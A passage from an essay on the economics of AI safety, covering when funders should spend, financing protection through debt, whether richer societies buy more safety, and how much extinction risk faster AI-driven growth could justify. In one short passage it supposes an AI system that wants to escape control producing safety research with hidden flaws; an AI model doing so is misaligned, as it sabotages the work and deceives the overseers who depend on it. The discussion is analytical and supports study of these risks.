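A commenter on Carol N's post quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks later money will achieve little because by then people will either have died or lost control, or be winning and have plenty of funds. Carol N replies that MacAskill cares less about survival than about how good the future will be if humanity survives. Money may still be useful for that after the danger in year 10 has passed, but Mowshowitz's objection seems right about preventing the danger itself.

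Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, calculated how fast funders should spend to maximise the chance that human-level AI goes well. In their model, funders can spend on research or on influence over AI developers, and whatever they don't spend keeps growing. The best rate ranged from about 5% to 35% of their capital a year. It was highest when safety was hard and AI was likely to arrive by 2030, and lowest when safety was hard and AI was likely to arrive around 2050. Funders who started with a tenth as much money did better by saving a larger share at first, until they had enough to make a difference.

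They also found that if funders learned a year ahead that the AI was coming and spent a fifth of their money in that year, the model's measure of success rose by 56%. All these results depend on guesses about how quickly extra spending loses its effect. In another model, from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best spending rate never exceeds 5% a year, even if AI arrives early, though its author doesn't believe the model is correct.

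### Work that money cannot hurry

Some work has to happen in sequence. Ord compares it to building a skyscraper, where builders must finish each storey before starting the next. If a line of research has four stages of two years each, people have to begin by year 2 to finish by year 10. If they start later, the $6 billion available in year 9 won't help them finish on time.

Starting early doesn't always require spending much early. A team costing $20 million a year for nine years would use less than a fifth of the billion, and the rest could keep growing. Ord is unsure how far ahead such work must begin, but the business examples he knows suggest a couple of years at most. Training people and building organisations early can also make later spending more effective.

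*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that superintelligent AI might not greatly speed up treaty negotiations, even if it speeds up research, and that some bargains are possible only early. Before anyone knows who will win the race to build such AI, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resulting wealth and power to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to share, and no fund could buy its agreement.

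*Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* points out that donors who wait in the hope of spending more wisely will know more next year mainly because somebody spent money this year and learned from it. If every donor waited, they would all learn much less.

### Whether AI will do the work cheaply

Waiting looks best if AI will soon do most safety research itself, because it would make little sense to spend heavily now on work that AI could quickly redo later. If the cost of a given piece of research halves every year, q is about −69%. By year 9, a dollar buys about 500 times as much research as today, and the invested billion buys about 3,000 times as much as a billion would now.

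But the same progress would bring the danger closer. Whether safety can wait depends on how much time people have between AI that can do safety research and AI that could kill them. In notes from 2026, David Africa expected that by mid-2027, if progress continued at a moderate pace, AI could take over open-ended experiments in machine learning but not a full research cycle. If dangerous systems arrived only months later, the steps that still needed people would hold up the research, however cheap the other steps had become.

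People would also need some way to check the work. An AI system that wanted to escape control could produce safety research with hidden flaws, and paying for more of it wouldn't help. Carol N thinks handing hundreds of billions of dollars to AI systems to solve this problem would look a lot like letting them take over. MacAskill worries that spending money well may depend on learning from real-world experience, which no amount of AI labour can speed up.

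A pause could provide the missing time. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) finds that the best strategy is often to develop the capability quickly and then wait briefly before fully deploying it. Money saved for the pause could buy a great deal of AI labour while the danger was still contained. But somebody would have to arrange the pause beforehand. Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

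Some spending now would make later AI labour more useful. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests collecting specialised data and defining precise research questions, because getting useful AI help even a few months sooner could matter a great deal. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* calls for funders to spend between $1 billion and $50 billion a year on AI safety over the next two to three years, with much more of the work automated.

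### How descendants could pay for protection now

Even if safety can't wait, rich descendants could still pay for it. In *A World Climate Bank*, Broome and Foley (2016) developed this idea for climate policy and argued that the world could control climate change without anyone making a sacrifice.

They imagine two islands. Smog from factories on Windward Island blows over Leeward Island, whose people would gladly pay to stop it, but the wind is too strong for them to send anything back. The Windward islanders, however, have been floating gifts downwind to Leeward. They can cut the smog, keep some of the gifts to cover the cost, and leave both islands better off.

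People today leave their descendants roads, buildings and machines. They could build fewer of these and use the money to cut emissions, while consuming as much as before. Descendants would inherit less ordinary capital but a better climate, which would be worth more to them than the capital they gave up. Governments could fund the cuts by selling bonds. Savers who bought the bonds would put less into private investment, and the borrowing would raise interest rates, which would eliminate the projects with the lowest returns.

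Broome and Foley accept that this is not the best possible policy and that people today should make some sacrifice, but decades of failed climate talks have convinced them that governments will refuse. They also admit that the injustice remains. Someone who pays an attacker to stop has still been wronged, and the same would be true of people who had to pay an AI company not to endanger them. *Efficiency and Future Generations* combines such payments with a carbon price equal to the harm that emissions do. The equivalent for AI would be a charge on developers for the risk they impose, but estimates of that risk differ too much for anyone to set it with confidence.

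### Borrowing for a safety programme

Suppose the United States borrows $10 billion for AI safety, and the bonds displace investments that would have earned 20% a year. The country loses $2 billion of income in the first year. To keep consuming as much as before, people must invest $2 billion less, which lowers the next year's income further. The shortfall in capital grows by 20% a year and reaches $4 trillion by year 30.

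That is less than 1% of a year's output in an economy 20 times larger. If η is 1.5 and a year of life is worth six times yearly consumption today, people in year 30 would be better off on balance even if the programme had cut their risk of death by only one in 100,000. Everyone would enjoy a cleaner atmosphere, but the programme helps only if the catastrophe would otherwise have happened. If it was never going to happen, descendants lose the $4 trillion and get nothing back, like someone who insures a house that never burns down.

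It is also unclear what "no worse off" means for descendants when a large policy changes who is born. Broome (2024) says in *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024* that a new definition of efficiency can rescue the argument but makes it less important in practice.

Passing on the cost reduces the total sacrifice only when the displaced investments would have earned less than ρ + ηg. Losing $4 trillion in year 30 would reduce descendants' wellbeing as much as losing $45 billion would reduce the wellbeing of people today, so it would be better for people today to give up the $10 billion. If the displaced investments would have earned only 4%, descendants would lose $33 billion, equivalent to a loss of about $370 million today. A low bond yield doesn't prove that the displaced investments would have earned less than ρ + ηg, because a government may borrow at 2.75% while its bonds displace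 projects that would have earned much more.

### What debt cannot move

People alive now supply the money for the bonds, and later taxpayers repay later bondholders. Broome and Foley therefore stress that this isn't literally borrowing from the future. People can only divert researchers, computers and other resources that already exist. They can pass the cost on to descendants only by investing less, so they can pass on no more than the investment they give up.

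Lawlor (2016), in *The Absurdity of Economists’ Sacrifice-free Solutions to Climate Change*, sees a serious problem with financing climate policy by borrowing. If the world gives up fossil fuels and runs short of energy, borrowed money won't replace the missing energy. For AI safety, the scarce resources are skilled researchers and computing power. A research programme needs little of either compared with the whole economy, but if only a few hundred people can do the work, extra money may mostly raise their pay. A long slowdown in AI development is much harder to finance with debt, because it delays the growth that was supposed to repay it.

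Lawlor also doubts that people can cut investment without hurting themselves. Neglected roads damage cars within a few years, and officials rarely plan more than a few decades ahead, so nearly every project they approve brings some benefit to people already alive. He adds that a government that borrows for the climate can borrow less for schools or medical research.

The first of these objections is weaker when the riches are only thirty years away. A 30-year-old taxpayer would be 60 by then and share in the wealth and the protection, so the debt would mostly shift costs from one part of her life to another. Thirty-year bonds are also common, whereas Broome and Foley needed bonds lasting around 300 years. For people too old to see the boom, Broome and Foley suggest higher pensions. Today's workers would pay for these and, when they retire, get the money back from the next generation.

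The timing of the repayments matters a great deal. Fries and Quante (2023), in *Intergenerational Equitable Climate Change Mitigation*, modelled 60-year loans for cutting emissions, repaid in equal yearly instalments. The loans encouraged deeper cuts and lowered costs in the distant future, but the next few generations still bore a heavy burden. With explosive growth, equal instalments take a lot of money from people who aren't rich yet. On a thirty-year loan of $10 billion at 2.75%, instalments of about $490 million a year would reduce taxpayers' wellbeing as much as losing $3.2 billion today. A single repayment in year 30 would reduce it only as much as losing $250 million today, provided that growth does explode.

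## Whether richer societies choose more safety

People who are 20 or 100 times richer could afford far more protection than people can today, but they would still have to choose it. Economic theory predicts that they will if the value of extra money to them falls quickly enough as they get richer. Growth would then make the world safer in the long run, and slowing it could be a mistake.

### Health care as a luxury

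Health care made up 5.2% of Americans' total spending in 1950, 9.4% in 1975 and 15.4% in 2000. Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, ask whether this was a sensible response to getting richer. In their simplest model, a person's lifetime wellbeing is the number of years she lives multiplied by her wellbeing in each year. She can raise it by consuming more or by living longer. A third car adds little to her wellbeing in a year when she already has two, but an extra year of life adds a whole year's wellbeing.

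The best way to divide her income satisfies

health spending / other spending = e × v

where e is the percentage by which life expectancy rises when health spending rises by 1%. As before, v is the price of a year of life divided by yearly consumption, which is 6 for the average American. If e is 0.03, she should spend 18 dollars on health for every 100 dollars she spends on other things, or 15% of the total. With η at 2, v reaches 13 once her other spending has doubled and 69 once it has risen tenfold. The best health share is then 28% in the first case and 67% in the second. With η at 1, a tenfold rise takes the share only to 20%.

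This example keeps e fixed, but medicine has diminishing returns. Hall and Jones estimate that a 1% rise in health resources lowers deaths from causes other than accidents and murder by 0.25% to 0.4% among the very young and the middle-aged, but by only 0.04% among the oldest. These estimates depend on their assumption that better technology and higher spending caused two thirds of the fall in mortality after 1950. In most of their projections, the best health share passes 30% by 2050. When η is only 1.01, the best share slowly falls to 23%, because the returns to medicine shrink faster than the value of other spending.

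### When research can kill

In that model, growth affects health spending but not the reverse. In *Life and Growth*, Jones (2013; journal version 2016) lets concern for safety slow growth. He begins with a kind of Russian roulette in which each generation can either stop doing research or continue and accept a small chance that a discovery kills everyone. If success would raise consumption by 10% and η is 2, people as rich as the average American would accept a risk of up to 1.5%, but people ten times richer would accept only 0.13%. Eventually people are so rich that the gain isn't worth the risk, and research stops. This also happens when η is 1, though much later. When η is below 1, research can continue forever.

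In Jones's fuller model, research can also save lives. Some scientists and workers produce goods that people enjoy, and others produce goods that keep people alive, such as vaccines and pollution scrubbers. As mortality falls, fewer deaths remain to prevent, but people will pay more to prevent each one. The second effect outweighs the first if η is greater than 1 plus the percentage by which mortality falls when safety spending rises by 1%. Jones roughly estimates this percentage at 0.29, because American mortality fell 1.2% a year between 1960 and 2007 while health spending rose 4.1% a year. That would put the threshold for η at about 1.3, though it is probably lower because some of the fall in mortality had other causes. Most of the British estimates of η are above 1.3, but the corrected average from Elminejad and colleagues is 1.

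Above the threshold, people keep moving into safety work and consumption grows more slowly than it could. With η at 1.5, Jones calculates that consumption would grow at between 52% and 79% of the feasible rate in the long run. This weakens the case against sacrifice, because descendants who spend heavily on safety have less left for everything else. If the feasible rate were 10% a year and consumption grew at two thirds of that rate, it would rise 28-fold in fifty years instead of 148-fold. At the slower rate, a dollar given up today would have to bring descendants about $150 to break even, instead of $1,800.

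### Risk that rises and then falls

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, ask whether richer societies would also spend enough to survive the dangers that new technology brings. Their hazard rate, δ, is the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or something equally bad and permanent. Technology, A, sets the most that people could consume. They actually consume a share x of it, so consumption C equals Ax, and they give up the rest for safety. The sacrifice may take the form of a ban on a dangerous product or spending on pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

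δ = D × A^a × x^b

where D is a constant. In their simulation, a is 1 and b is 2. If technology doubles and x stays the same, the risk doubles. If technology doubles and people keep their consumption where it was, x halves and the risk falls by half. People can reduce the risk this way whenever b is greater than a. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that it is, because otherwise no society could stay safe without giving up nearly all its consumption.

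An imaginary planner chooses x. If people consume 1% more, this year's wellbeing rises in proportion to C × u′(C), which equals C^(1−η). The hazard rate rises by b percent, which endangers all the wellbeing that people can expect in the future. Call that amount W. The planner raises consumption until the gain equals the loss:

C^(1−η) = b × δ × W

Rearranging gives the risk that the planner accepts:

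δ = C^(1−η) / (bW)

While people are poor, extra consumption is worth so much that the planner gives up none of it for safety, and the risk rises with technology. Once people are rich enough for safety to be worthwhile, the last formula applies. If η is above 1, W approaches a ceiling and the risk falls as consumption grows. The risk halves each time consumption quadruples if η is 1.5, or each time consumption doubles if η is 2. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and many think pollution follows one as countries get richer.

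Survival also requires the risk to fall fast enough. If the yearly risks add up to infinity over time, a catastrophe is certain eventually. In this model, humanity has a chance of lasting only if η is above 1. When η is exactly 1, the yearly risk falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow, and when η is lower, the risk settles at a constant level.

A value of η high enough to make extra money nearly useless to rich descendants would therefore also make them careful. Anyone who opposes gifts to them because η is 1.5 should expect them to spend a lot on safety. But economists don't know what η is for people a hundred times richer than people today. If it drops below 1 at such incomes, both conclusions become doubtful.

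Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation starts in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Technology grows 2% a year, η is 1.5, and the yearly risk today is 0.1%. The risk rises for about another 25 years and then slowly declines. In the simulation, humanity has about a 65% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe of its own making. Nobody makes any sacrifice for safety until the risk peaks, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit is unappealing. They note that a small change to the hazard formula would fix this without affecting the long run.

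### Why faster growth can lower total risk

Suppose first that the hazard rate depends only on technology. Humanity then has to pass through each level of technology, and some are more dangerous than others. If technology advances twice as fast, people spend half as long at each level, so the yearly risks add up to half as much. The yearly risk may still rise for a while, because people reach the dangerous levels sooner. If technology stops advancing, humanity faces the risk at its current level indefinitely. At a constant 0.1% a year, it has only a 0.005% chance of lasting 10,000 years.

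The planner's choices strengthen this effect. Faster growth makes people rich, and therefore careful, sooner. It also makes the future more valuable, which gives the planner a reason to be more careful now. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that a sudden ten-year leap in technology today would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. But if technology permanently grew 10% a year instead of 2%, people would spend a fifth as long at each level of technology, and the chance of survival would rise from 65% to at least 92%.

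In the newest version of the paper, from December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and could easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth brings both more consumption and less risk.

This isn't an argument against regulation. In the model, growth makes people safer largely because it brings strict regulation sooner.

### When faster growth raises the risk

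The result assumes that everything affecting the risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve at their own pace, regardless of technology. The hazard rate is proportional to A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and t is time in years. Suppose the risk starts at 1% a year. The chance of a catastrophe over all time is about 2% if technology grows in proportion to the square root of 1 + t, but a catastrophe is eventually certain if technology grows in proportion to (1 + t)^1.5.

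An AI boom could easily be unbalanced in this way, since AI may improve much faster than laws and treaties. In that case, it would be better to speed up protective technology than technology in general. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues that giving safer technologies a several-year head start could be quite valuable if transformative AI may come soon.

Developing a technology may also be more dangerous than having it. An experiment with a virus can go wrong while someone performs it, and a new AI system might do its damage soon after its developers switch it on. If each experiment carries the same risk whenever it happens, hurrying doesn't change the total risk, though stopping altogether would prevent the remaining experiments. If experiments are more dangerous when they come close together, perhaps because people have less time to learn from each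 one, hurrying raises the total. If the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of development raised to the power z, doubling the speed multiplies the total risk by 2^(z−1). This leaves the total unchanged when z is 1 and raises it by 41% when z is 1.5.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a planner responds to faster development with stricter safety measures. Once such measures are in place, a brief acceleration raises total risk only if z is greater than 1 + b/(η − 1), which is 5 with the values from their simulation. They warn that this result may be too optimistic, because the model assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments. Monitoring wastewater for new pathogens does that, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

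The two kinds of danger can also occur together. In the December 2025 version, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that the safest growth rate may then be limited but stays above zero as long as existing technology poses any risk. For AI, much depends on which danger is larger. If the main danger is the first system capable of taking control, developers need time to test it, and general economic growth won't provide that time.

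Governments may also fail to act as the planner would. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Shulman and Thornley's view that actual policy is far from the best possible, but think slowing technology would lower total risk only if the failure were severe and long-lasting. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, warn that poor coordination, or AI systems whose values become fixed too early, could keep the risk from ever falling.

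The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that wealth would make people safe from the worst dangers. According to an online *Summary* of his paper *High risk, low reward*, he criticises a 2020 version of the model, by Aschenbrenner alone, in which existential risk comes from consumption. Thorstad thinks the most worrying risks come from advancing technology, and that without the link to consumption the model gives little reason to expect them to fall. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, which critiques the same version and was written with input from Trammell, also finds some strong objections and advises readers not to change their views much because of the model.

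Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their current model is robust to Thorstad's criticism. The model lets technology raise the risk directly, even if people consume the same share of what they could. But it assumes that b is greater than a, so people can always use the income from new technology to more than offset its dangers. That may be true of pollution, but nobody has measured it for engineered pathogens or superhuman AI, so Thorstad's doubt remains reasonable.

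### What people pay for safety as they get richer

The earlier formula predicts that the price of a year of life rises by η + 1/v percent when consumption rises by 1%. Since v is about 6, we can infer η from estimates of how the value of a statistical life (VSL) rises with income.

| Evidence on the VSL | Rise in VSL when income rises 1% | Implied η |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison across studies | Less than 1% | Below 0.8 |
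| Two studies of changes over time | About 2% | About 1.8 |
| American figures from 1940 to 2024 | About 1.2% | About 1 |

The first row comes from a 2003 review by Viscusi and Aldy, and the second from work by Costa and Kahn and by Hammitt and colleagues, all of which Jones discusses. The third follows from Trammell and Jones's figures for the growth of the American VSL, after adjusting for inflation.

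Comparing studies can show whether richer groups have a higher VSL, but not that income is the reason, because the studies also differ in their methods and in the people they cover. Changes over time are closer to what an AI boom would bring, since everyone gets richer together, but attitudes to death may also change. The long American series also switches sources after 1980. So the evidence on the VSL doesn't settle whether η is above 1, which determines whether humanity can survive in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model.

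Health spending gives the theory more support, at least for whole countries. Jones reports that its share of GDP rose in all 16 rich countries with data for both 1971 and 2010. Comparisons between countries also suggest that health spending rises more than proportionally with income. But Hall and Jones acknowledge that richer people in the United States spend a smaller share of their income on health than poorer people do. They think insurance may explain this, because it limits how much people's care depends on their own income.

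Jones also describes a study that used oil price changes to isolate the effect of local income on hospital spending in the southern United States. Spending rose by only 0.7% for each 1% rise in income. He points out that the income gains were temporary, so people may have saved much of the money, and local, so insurers had little reason to offer different policies.

Comparisons between individuals show what people buy with more money when medicine, laws and insurance stay the same, but not what happens when a whole society gets richer and changes all three. National trends include those changes, but also the effects of an ageing population and expensive new treatments. Hall and Jones reply that people develop and use expensive treatments because they value longer lives more as they get richer. That is plausible, but the trends alone can't prove it.

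Research has shifted towards health too. Jones estimates that health's share of American research spending rose from about 7% in 1960 to about 25% in 2007. The share of American patents for drugs and medical equipment rose from about 4% in 1963 to more than 13% in 1999. This fits his model, although researchers may be following the growth in health spending, whatever caused it. He also cautions that health care is not the same as safety, since it includes cosmetic surgery but not safer highways.

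There is much less data on existential risk. Three hundred years ago, hardly anyone had thought of humanity destroying itself. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020, roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the sacrifice, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of efforts to prevent smaller disasters. Either way, the sacrifice has grown as people have become richer, which the theory predicts. But people have discovered new dangers over the same period, so this is weak evidence that wealth was the cause.

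### New goods make caution more expensive

Trammell's work on new goods gives a reason to expect less caution from rich descendants. The amount people will pay for an extra year of life rises quickly with income mainly because each extra dollar is worth less to them as they get richer, and new goods slow that decline.

In the earlier example, spending grows 10% a year for fifty years and the range of products grows 6% a year. Suppose each product adds separately to wellbeing and η is 2. With only today's products, descendants 148 times richer would, as before, give up about 9% of a year's consumption to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of losing the year. With the new products as well, they would give up about 0.5%. If the range of products grew as fast as spending, they would give up 0.06%, the same share as people today would.

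In this example, the new products would also give the descendants about 20 times as much wellbeing per year of life as they would have with only today's products. People today would therefore have more reason to protect their descendants and less reason to expect those descendants to protect themselves.

New goods don't seem to have had such a strong effect so far. Americans gained many new products between 1950 and 2000, and health's share of their spending still nearly tripled. But much of what they bought was new medicine, so the figures don't show how they would have responded if inventors had produced only new luxuries.

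### Dangers that nobody can escape alone

Estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) come mostly from choices that protect the person making them. When everyone shares the protection, each person would prefer that others pay for it, no matter how rich they all are.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose ten equal countries each create a tenth of the world's risk and care only about their own citizens. Each ignores nine tenths of the harm it might do, so together they accept about ten times as much risk as a single planner would. Growth would eventually offset this, because richer countries are more careful even when they are selfish. But with η at 1.5, consumption would have to rise 100-fold to bring the risk down to what the planner would accept today. That would take 46 years at 10% growth, and an AI catastrophe may well come sooner.

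An agreement between the countries could lower the risk much earlier, but they may fear one another too much to make one. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum post that introduced an early draft of the model, points out that fear of rivals can lead people to develop dangerous technology no matter how rich they are. A country that already has everything it wants might still rush to build a powerful AI system if it believed an enemy would otherwise build one first.

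## How much extinction risk faster growth is worth

The argument against sacrifice also weakens the case for taking risks to speed up growth. If an extra dollar does very little for people who are already rich, they lose little when people today slow growth down. Someone who refuses to pay for AI safety because descendants will be rich anyway can't consistently object that a slowdown would hurt those descendants too much.

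With η at 2, the earlier utility function gives a yearly wellbeing of 7 − 1/c, where c is 1 for the average American today. Fifty years of 2% growth would raise it from 6 to 6.6, and fifty years of 10% growth would raise it to almost 7. Growing at 10% instead of 2% would therefore make society 55 times richer but its people only about 5% better off, while extinction would eliminate all of their wellbeing.

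### A one-time gamble on 10% growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper published in a journal in 2024, Jones calculates how much extinction risk such a gain could justify. Jones assumes that without advanced AI, consumption per person grows 2% a year forever. With it, consumption per person grows 10% a year, but there is a one-time chance, δ, that everyone dies as soon as people start using it.

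He adds up everyone's wellbeing over time. Pure time preference and deaths reduce the weight of later years, while births increase it, and in his baseline these combine to a net discount of 2% a year. With η at 2, total wellbeing per person alive today is then

7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + g)

This comes to 325 at 2% growth and 341.7 at 10%. The gamble is worth taking if (1 − δ) × 341.7 is more than 325, so the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%. The table gives the limits for other cases. The row for an η of 1.5 is an addition calculated with the same formula.

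| η | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 17% | 34% | 38% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

When η is 2, even infinite consumption, starting immediately, would justify an extinction risk of only 7.1%. It would give everyone a wellbeing of 7 from the first day, for a total of 350, which is barely more than the total from 10% growth. Ordinary growth would also eventually bring people close to a wellbeing of 7. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level forever, infinite consumption would justify a risk of 14%.

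When η is 1.01, wellbeing still has a ceiling, but at 106 it is nearly 18 times today's level, so people have far more to gain. When η is 1 or less, there is no ceiling, and infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and points out that many economists use values above 1. But the corrected average from Elminejad and colleagues was 1, and an unappealing result is a better reason to distrust the utility function at extreme consumption than to believe η is above 1.

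Two people who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about whether to go ahead if they use different values of η. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is well above the limit when η is 2, roughly at it when η is 1.5, and far below it when η is close to 1.

### Waiting or stopping early

These limits assume that people must take the gamble now or never. If they could wait for safer AI, in this model they often should. With η at 2, postponing the faster growth by a year reduces total wellbeing by about 0.2%, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.2 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to lower it by 1.6 points. With η close to 1, even a one-year delay would have to lower it by about 0.7 points.

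Jones also uses a simpler model to study how long people should use an AI that brings 10% growth and a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use, with no growth at other times. In this model, people should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. At that point, the 1% risk is an expected loss equal to 10% of consumption, which is as much as another year of use would add.

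A year of life is worth six times a year's consumption today, and people should stop pursuing faster growth when that ratio reaches ten. With η at 1, this takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and people run a one-in-three risk of extinction. With η at 2, it takes 4.5 years, and the total risk is 4%. If the yearly risk were 2%, people should stop at a ratio of five, and since the ratio is already higher than that, they should never start.

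Assuming that growth stops without AI overstates the case for using it. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, adds ordinary growth of 2% a year after people switch the AI off. With η close to 1, this cuts the best period of use from 37 years to 15. With η at 2 and ordinary discount rates, the added growth means people should not use the AI at all.

### Longer lives do not lose value as money does

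An AI that could raise growth to 10% would probably also improve medicine. Jones supposes that it cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. This raises the highest acceptable extinction risk from 4.9% to 29% when η is 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% when η is 3.

Wellbeing in any one year has a ceiling, which limits the gains from extra consumption but not from extra years of life. In the formula, halving the death rate lowers the net discount from 2% to 1.5%, which raises total wellbeing by a third even if growth doesn't change. That alone would justify a 25% extinction risk. Better medicine is therefore a much stronger reason to accept the risk from AI than greater wealth is.

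However, the gain comes from having more people alive. Jones keeps the birth rate the same, so the population grows faster when fewer people die. If births fell by as much as deaths, the population would be no larger than before and the limit would return to 4.9%, even though everyone lived twice as long. In another of Jones's examples, the number of births each year is fixed, but doubling life expectancy still doubles the population.

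The high limits also depend on there being no safer way to get the same medicine. If specialised AI or ordinary research could halve the death rate without any risk of extinction, people would live longer whether or not they risked extinction for faster growth. The limit for 10% growth would then be 4.3% with η at 2.

Caring more about the distant future can raise or lower the extinction risk worth accepting. When Jones lowers the net discount to 0.55% a year, the limit for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with η at 2, because extinction now destroys more value. But if AI also halves the death rate, the net discount falls to 0.05%, the future counts eleven times as much, and the limit rises to 91%. This result depends on the population growing faster for thousands of years, which is a poor reason to accept a 90% chance of extinction.

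### A check with a different value of life

Growiec and Prettner ask the same question in an April 2026 revision of *The Economics of p(doom)*. They compare 1.75% growth without advanced AI with 30% growth after AI takes over the main decisions in the economy. With ρ at 3%, the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is 45% for η = 1, 0.28% for η = 1.5, and about 0.001% for η = 2. For η = 0.7, any risk short of certainty is acceptable.

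This supports Jones's conclusion that much depends on whether η is above 1. But Growiec and Prettner's limits for higher values of η are far lower than his, mainly because they value life differently. They set wellbeing to zero at the minimum consumption people need to survive. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which would mean someone could live on roughly a dollar a year.

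With η at 1.5, people are then already within half a percent of the ceiling, so growth can add almost nothing. A year of life would be worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with six times in Jones's figures. Using Jones's value and changing nothing else raises the limit from 0.28% to about 16%. The 0.28% limit is therefore weak evidence that people should accept almost no risk.

Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI that is certain to kill everyone after a delay. In their baseline, people should accept such an AI if extinction comes at least 196 years after the takeover. This is nearly the same limit in another form, because everything after year 196 gets about 0.28% of the total weight at a discount rate of 3%. With Jones's value of life, 63 years would be enough. Few people who reject pure time preference would accept such a trade.

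### Bostrom's case for speed

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) treats longer life as the main benefit and counts only people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a medical revolution everyone now alive will die within decades. He therefore compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

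In his simplest model, people either launch superintelligence now or never do. Without it, they live another 40 years on average. With it, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

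The 97% limit depends on giving a year of life a thousand years from now the same weight as next year. If people discount future years at 3%, as they do in some of Bostrom's other models, the limit falls to 44%, or to 15% if they gain only 20 years. Jones's model would give a limit of about 50%, close to the 44%, with η at 2 and a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Much of the apparent disagreement between Jones and Bostrom is therefore about how much AI could extend life.

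Bostrom's fuller models let people delay the launch while safety research lowers the risk, but each person has about a 2.5% chance of dying during each year of waiting. Waiting another year is worthwhile if the research lowers the risk by more than 2.5% multiplied by the chance that an immediate launch would succeed. At a risk of 50%, for example, research that removes a tenth of the risk in a year gains about 5 percentage points, while the delay loses about 1.25. The table shows some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, without discounting.

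| Risk if people launch now | Research removes 1% of the remaining risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Very slow research often makes waiting pointless, and very fast research soon makes it unnecessary.

The answers can change sharply with the assumptions. Suppose the extinction risk is 50% and research cuts the remaining risk by 1% each year. Without discounting, people should launch at once. With a 3% discount rate, they should wait 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, they should launch at once. If each additional year of life is worth slightly less than the one before, they should wait 4.4 years. The models are therefore more useful for showing which assumptions matter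 than for choosing a launch date.

In his most detailed models, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once the dangerous system exists, because researchers can study the system and use it to help them. Progress slows again after a year or so, when the easiest problems have been solved. This is why the pause he often recommends, of a few months or years, comes after development rather than before. If people can also test the system, they should launch sooner when it passes and wait longer when it fails.

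Bostrom would prefer a pause in which the leading company uses its lead over rivals to take extra precautions. Such a pause would end by itself when a rival caught up. A government ban could last too long or drive the work to less careful developers. Computing power might also keep improving during a ban, so that AI advanced dangerously fast once the ban ended. But Bostrom thinks the leading companies are only a few months apart, which leaves little time for the pause he prefers.

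People would also disagree about the best launch date. The old and the sick have reason to prefer an earlier one because they have less time to wait, as do people whose lives are going badly, because they have less to lose. Bostrom thinks society should usually launch earlier if it gives extra weight to the worst off, as prioritarians recommend. Poorer people should also accept more risk for growth, for the same reason that richer people accept less in Jones's Russian roulette example.

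### Objections to counting only present people

Haggstrom's main objection in *Full speed ahead!* is that Bostrom's paper leaves out future generations. Bostrom acknowledges this limit and says that his results do not by themselves support any policy, but Haggstrom thinks these caveats let him argue for speed while avoiding responsibility for the conclusion. In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied that he does not regard the person-affecting view as correct all things considered, but that it might be part of a better view, so its implications are worth working out. He added that governments act more as though they want to benefit their present citizens than as though all possible future people count equally.

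That may be true, but present people can care about later generations without counting them equally, and even moderate concern can justify a much longer wait. Suppose the extinction risk starts at 20% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. People who care only about their own life expectancy would wait eight months. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that life expectancy for later generations, they could wait almost 11 years, and the risk at launch would be 6% instead of 19%.

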